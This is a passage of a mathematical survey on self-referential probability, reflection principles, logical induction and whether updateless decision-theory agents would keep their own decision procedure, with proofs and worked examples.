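if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < p(A) < b) = 1

It follows that if the reasoner gives any positive probability to a ≤ p(A) ≤ b, then P(A) does lie between a and b, inclusive. Otherwise, P(A) would be below a or above b, and the reasoner would be certain of that.

Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the reasoner's probability for the statement were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so would give the statement probability 1. If it were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that the statement is false, and so would give it probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 0.3. The reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but assigns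 probability 0.3 to its being below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more. This is consistent because the reflection principle applies only to open intervals, and no open interval that ends at 0.3 contains 0.3.

With a probability threshold c for belief, such as 0.9, it now matters whether belief requires a probability of at least c or strictly above c, because self-referential sentences can have a probability of exactly c.

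- If belief requires at least 0.9, then G means that p(G) < 0.9, and P(G) is 0.9. The reasoner believes G, but gives only probability 0.1 to believing it. Axiom 4 is false.
- If belief requires more than 0.9, then G means that p(G) ≤ 0.9, and P(G) is again 0.9. Axiom 4 is true of the reasoner for every A, because if P(A) > 0.9, then P(p(A) > 0.9) = 1. But the reasoner gives the instance □G→□□G a probability of only 0.9, so it does not believe it.

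The second case shows that introspection can hold for a reasoner, as long as the reasoner does not have to be certain that it holds. This answers the question that Cieśliński and colleagues' qualification left open, at least for thresholds below 1.

The two assumptions of *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* give a weaker form of introspection, which applies only to bounds that the system proves. If ⊢ a < p(A) < b, then ⊢ p(a < p(A) < b) = 1 by Nec. Suppose the reasoner's probability for rain in Lima is 0.85, but the system does not prove any bounds for it. The reflection principle guarantees that the reasoner knows this probability is between 0.8 and 0.9, but Demski's assumptions do not. However, Demski's assumptions also work for exact values that the system proves, because ⊢ p(A) = 0.3 gives ⊢ p(p(A) = 0.3) = 1.

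### Why such probabilities exist

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem concerns a map that assigns to each point of a suitable space a set of points of the same space. Under certain conditions, some point belongs to its own set. For a consistent theory T whose axioms do not mention p, the proof goes as follows:

1. Consider all coherent probability functions that give the axioms of T probability 1. They form a convex set, since any mixture of two of them is another one, and the set is also compact.
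2. Assign to each such P the set f(P) of those functions Q that are certain of all open bounds on P. So whenever a < P(A) < b, Q gives a < p(A) < b probability 1.
3. f(P) is not empty, because we can take a model of T and let p stand for P in it. It is convex because a mixture of two functions that are certain of something is also certain of it.
4. Suppose P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, the functions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on approach Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). If a < P(A) < b, then a < Pₙ(A) < b from some n on. Qₙ is then certain of this bound, so Q is too. Hence Q is in f(P).
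5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P is in f(P). This P is certain of all open bounds on itself.

Step 4 depends on the intervals being open, because an exact statement such as p(A) = 0.3 could be true of P without being true of any Pₙ.

The 30% sentence illustrates the theorem. Every Q in f(P) gives the sentence probability 1 if P gives it less than 0.3, and probability 0 if P gives it more than 0.3. When P gives it exactly 0.3, Q only has to be certain that the value is arbitrarily close to 0.3, so Q can give the sentence any probability, including 0.3. If Q had to be certain of the exact value, its probability for the sentence would jump from 1 to 0 at 0.3 and never equal P's.

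The proof provides no way to compute P. Yudkowsky warned in the announcement that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until there was a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

### What the reasoner cannot believe about itself

The reflection principle is a fact about P that we state from outside. We might also want the reasoner to believe it. Let R be the sentence "p is coherent, and for all A, a and b, if a < p(A) < b, then p(a < p(A) < b) = 1". It was already known when the principle was introduced that a reasoner that satisfies it cannot be certain that it does. Jessica Taylor later proved that such a reasoner cannot even give R a positive probability.

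Suppose P is coherent, satisfies the reflection principle and gives R a positive probability. Take the earlier sentence S, with ⊢ S↔p(S) < 1.

1. ⊢ (R∧p(S) < 1)→p(p(S) < 1) = 1, by the definition of R.
2. ⊢ (R∧p(S) < 1)→p(S) = 1, since R includes coherence and S is provably equivalent to p(S) < 1.
3. ⊢ R→p(S) = 1, by PL from line 2, since probabilities are at most 1.
4. P(p(S) = 1) is at least P(R), by line 3, so it is positive.
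5. P(S) = 1, because if P(S) were below 1, the reflection principle would give p(S) = 1 probability 0.
6. P(S) is below 1, by line 4, because S is false if p(S) = 1. This contradicts line 5.

Taylor's collaborators had hoped that an agent could start with a small probability for its own reflection principle and gain more self-trust by conditioning on it repeatedly. The theorem rules this out, because conditioning cannot raise a probability of 0.

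A coherent reasoner can be certain of R if it does not itself satisfy the reflection principle. But by line 3, it is then certain that p(S) = 1, and so it gives S probability 0. It is therefore wrong about its own beliefs, because it is certain that it assigns S probability 1.

An approximate version works better. For any particular A, a and b, and any positive ε, the reasoner is certain of

a < p(A) < b → p(a−ε < p(A) < b+ε) > 1−ε

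If P(A) is below a or above b, the reasoner is certain that the left side is false. Otherwise P(A) lies strictly between a−ε and b+ε, so the reasoner is certain of these wider bounds. By a second use of the reflection principle, it is also certain that it assigns them a probability above 1−ε.

Being certain of each instance is weaker than being certain of the single statement that covers all A, a and b. In the discussion of Taylor's result, one participant recalled that Christiano had a proof that the general statement is impossible for small ε. Another sketched a possible proof, but thought it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle.

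The sentence S also reveals a defect in the reasoner's view of numbers. If P(S) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of S, which would make P(S) equal to 1, so P(S) must be 1. The reasoner is therefore certain of S, which says that p(S) < 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that p(S) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. So 1−p(S) must be positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n, which is impossible if the ordinary numbers are the only ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that every such distribution gives probability zero to the theories that describe only ordinary numbers. This resembles the ω-inconsistency of FS. The defect need not affect purely arithmetical statements, because T can contain every arithmetical truth.

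### Axioms for self-referential probability

Cieśliński and colleagues list axioms for p and ask what else can be added, instead of looking for a single distribution. Their basic system, RKf, is the one that satisfies both of Demski's assumptions. Its axioms include the laws of finite additivity and a schema under which a mathematical sentence that does not contain p has probability 1 exactly when it is true.

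In RKf, Nec is a rule, and it has to stay one. Let Prov be ordinary provability in RKf or in an extension of it. Nec guarantees that each theorem has probability 1, but a consistent system cannot prove the general principle

Prov(A)→p(A) = 1

If A is ⊥, the system would prove that if ⊥ is provable, then p(⊥) = 1. Since the system also proves p(⊥) = 0, it would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

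Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent system could prove the conditional version, p(A | Prov(A)) = 1 whenever Prov(A) has positive probability. The same argument shows that it could not. Prov(⊥) does not mention p, so if it is true, it has probability 1. The conditional version would then give ⊥ probability 1 given Prov(⊥), but RKf gives it 0. So the system would again prove ¬Prov(⊥).

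They reject the rule that infers A from a proof that A has probability 1, because certainty is no guarantee of truth. They also examine a kind of self-trust that many philosophers take for granted:

p(A | p(A) = a) = a, whenever p(A) = a has positive probability

This principle lets the reasoner treat its own probabilities as good advice. Bas van Fraassen called it "uncontroversial", but it is inconsistent with RKf. The sentence S is false if p(S) = 1. So if p(S) = 1 had positive probability, the probability of S conditional on p(S) = 1 would be 0, but the principle requires it to be 1. The system therefore proves that p(S) = 1 has probability 0, and hence that p(S) = 1. Nec then gives p(S) = 1 probability 1, a contradiction.

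Trust in one's future beliefs can fail for the same reason. Catrin Campbell-Moore considered the principle that today's probability for A, conditional on tomorrow's probability for A being between a and b, should also be between a and b. Let F be the sentence "tomorrow's probability for F will be below 0.3".

- If tomorrow's probability is 0.3 or more, F is false. Conditioning on this would give F probability 0, but the principle requires at least 0.3. So today's reasoner must give this case probability 0.
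- The reasoner is then certain that tomorrow's probability is below 0.3, and hence certain of F. But the principle now requires a probability of at most 0.3 for F.

Campbell-Moore's *How to express selfreferential probability* takes a different approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which a paradoxical sentence can be neither true nor false. Some sentences have only a range of probabilities, which can be the whole interval from 0 to 1. Introspection is then stated with a truth predicate. If the sentence "p(A) is at least r" is true, it has probability 1. The principle is consistent in this form, but it does not apply to a paradoxical A for which "p(A) is at least r" is neither true nor false.

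RKf has a model with the ordinary whole numbers only because it does not require countable additivity. An adaptation of McGee's argument about FS shows that adding this requirement leaves the system consistent but makes it ω-inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as an outright contradiction.

### Self-trust in logical induction

The reasoners so far are certain of every theorem, and RKf requires certainty of every mathematical truth. No computer could do this. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) points out that arithmetic cannot even define probabilities that have to agree with the ordinary whole numbers, because the definition would also define truth.

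In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns about mathematics gradually. On day n, it gives each sentence a probability Pₙ, which we can think of as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

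A logical inductor satisfies Nec and RM only in the limit. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Then "if 1+1=2, the 87,653rd digit of π is 7" is a theorem, so by RM the reasoner should be at least as confident that the digit is 7 as that 1+1=2. But a logical inductor may at first give a probability of about 10% to the digit being 7.

Its introspection theorem is also about the limit. Take any efficiently computable sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, with bounds aₙ and bₙ, which may depend continuously on the prices. Let δₙ be efficiently computable positive margins that shrink to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

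- If Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between aₙ+δₙ and bₙ−δₙ, then the price of "aₙ < pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ" on day n is above 1−εₙ.
- If Pₙ(Aₙ) lies outside the interval from aₙ−δₙ to bₙ+δₙ, then that price is below εₙ.

Here pₙ denotes the prices on day n. If the inductor kept underpricing true statements about its own prices, a trader could buy them cheaply. The prices are computable, so the statements would eventually be proved and the trader would collect $1 for each share. The margins are necessary because a trader's orders have to depend continuously on the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a bound.

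For each n, let Cₙ be a sentence equivalent to "pₙ(Cₙ) < 0.3". If its price were repeatedly clearly below 0.3, Cₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could buy for less than 30 cents a share that pays $1. If the price were repeatedly clearly above 0.3, Cₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling. So the price of Cₙ approaches 0.3 as n grows. In Christiano's version, the corresponding probability is exactly 0.3.

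The self-trust theorem compares today's beliefs with those of a later day f(n), where f(n) has to be computable in time polynomial in f(n). Choose efficiently computable thresholds rₙ and positive widths δₙ. Let Iₙ be 0 if the later probability of Aₙ is at most rₙ, let it be 1 if that probability is at least rₙ+δₙ, and let it rise evenly in between. Write [Aₙ] for the number that is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for the expected value on day n. Then

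Eₙ([Aₙ]×Iₙ) ≥ rₙ×Eₙ(Iₙ)

up to an error that shrinks to 0. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give Aₙ a probability above rₙ, it already gives Aₙ a probability of at least rₙ on that supposition.

Without the gradual transition, the theorem would be false for sentences like F. Suppose Iₙ were 1 if the later probability is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. The inductor's probability for F is about 0.3 today, so it gives probability 0.7 to the later probability being at least 0.3. F is false in that case, so the left side is 0, while the right side is 0.3×0.7, or 0.21. With a transition of width 0.01, Iₙ is almost 0, because the later probability differs from 0.3 by much less than 0.01, and both sides are close to 0.

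This kind of trust does not need T, K or 4, and it extends to beliefs the inductor cannot yet predict. But the theorems do not establish how soon the errors become small, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical.

### Do expected-utility maximizers keep their decision procedure?

An agent that trusts its later self should not want to replace that self's decision procedure. *Understanding Trust* studies this for updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. A UDT agent pays on heads, because committing to pay earns it $45 on average.

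An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues first assume that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behavior. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying itself, so the agent never strictly prefers self-modification. But making every decision in advance conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

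UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its responses can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice, without remembering the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red. Such an agent might want to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases. The simplest way is to assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers self-modification, but Demski and colleagues find the assumption unjustified because it amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

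Their main theorem replaces it with more specific assumptions. Let o be the present observation and o′ a different one.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself self-modifying |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | modifying the response to o′ is worth as much as only pretending to, on the condition that the agent gives the new response anyway |
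| Faith in Joint Argmax | the agent expects the response to o′ from the best pair of responses to do at least as well as if it knew which response that was |
| Action Coordination | the agent is certain that the best response to o′ on its own is also the one from the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 |

Suppose the agent considers an action m at o that would change its response at o′ to b. The proof compares expected utilities:

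1. Doing m is worth as much as pretending to do m, given that the response at o′ is b, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best pair of responses to o and o′.
3. The best pair is worth at most as much as the best response at o, given that the response at o′ is whichever one belongs to the best pair, by Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. This is worth as much as the best response at o, given that the response at o′ is whatever UDT 1.0 chooses, by Action Coordination.
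5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so we can drop the condition. What remains is the value of the best response at o that does not modify the agent.

So m is not strictly better than leaving the decision procedure alone. An appendix proves this from slightly different assumptions about coordination and the value of the best response.

No step needs axiom K for a threshold. Steps 4 and 5 replace or drop conditions by using statements of probability 1, which loses no probability, whereas K would require combining two uncertain beliefs without loss. The proof also does not use axiom 4, since no step goes from □A to □□A.

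However, several assumptions concern the agent's expectations about its own expectations. Exact self-knowledge would guarantee Faith in Joint Argmax, because the agent would know which response belongs to the best pair. With the other assumptions, it could then predict its own response at o′, and the theorem would no longer satisfy the Vingean principle. Without that knowledge, the agent has to know how good its response will be before knowing what it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding it, and regard the assumption as too strong.

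One suggestion is to use Christiano's framework to make the nested expectations precise. But the reflection principle alone does not ensure good decisions, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement pointed out. Let X be a sentence equivalent to p(X) < 0.1, so that P(X) = 0.1. Action 1 pays 10 if X is false and 0 if X is true, while action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 should be worth about 9. But if the agent is certain that it will take action 2, it gives action 1 probability 0, and the reflection principle does not determine the probability of X conditional on action 1. The agent can set that conditional probability above 0.5, which makes action 1 look worse than action 2, so it takes action 2, as it expected.

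Logical induction would at least make the agent's beliefs computable, but an inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so a UDT agent may make a bad commitment because it looked good according to those beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on these beliefs would make a tiling theorem possible, but have not proved one. They call their present theorems mathematical sketches, and note that any property a tiling proof relies on must also persist from one version of the agent to the next.
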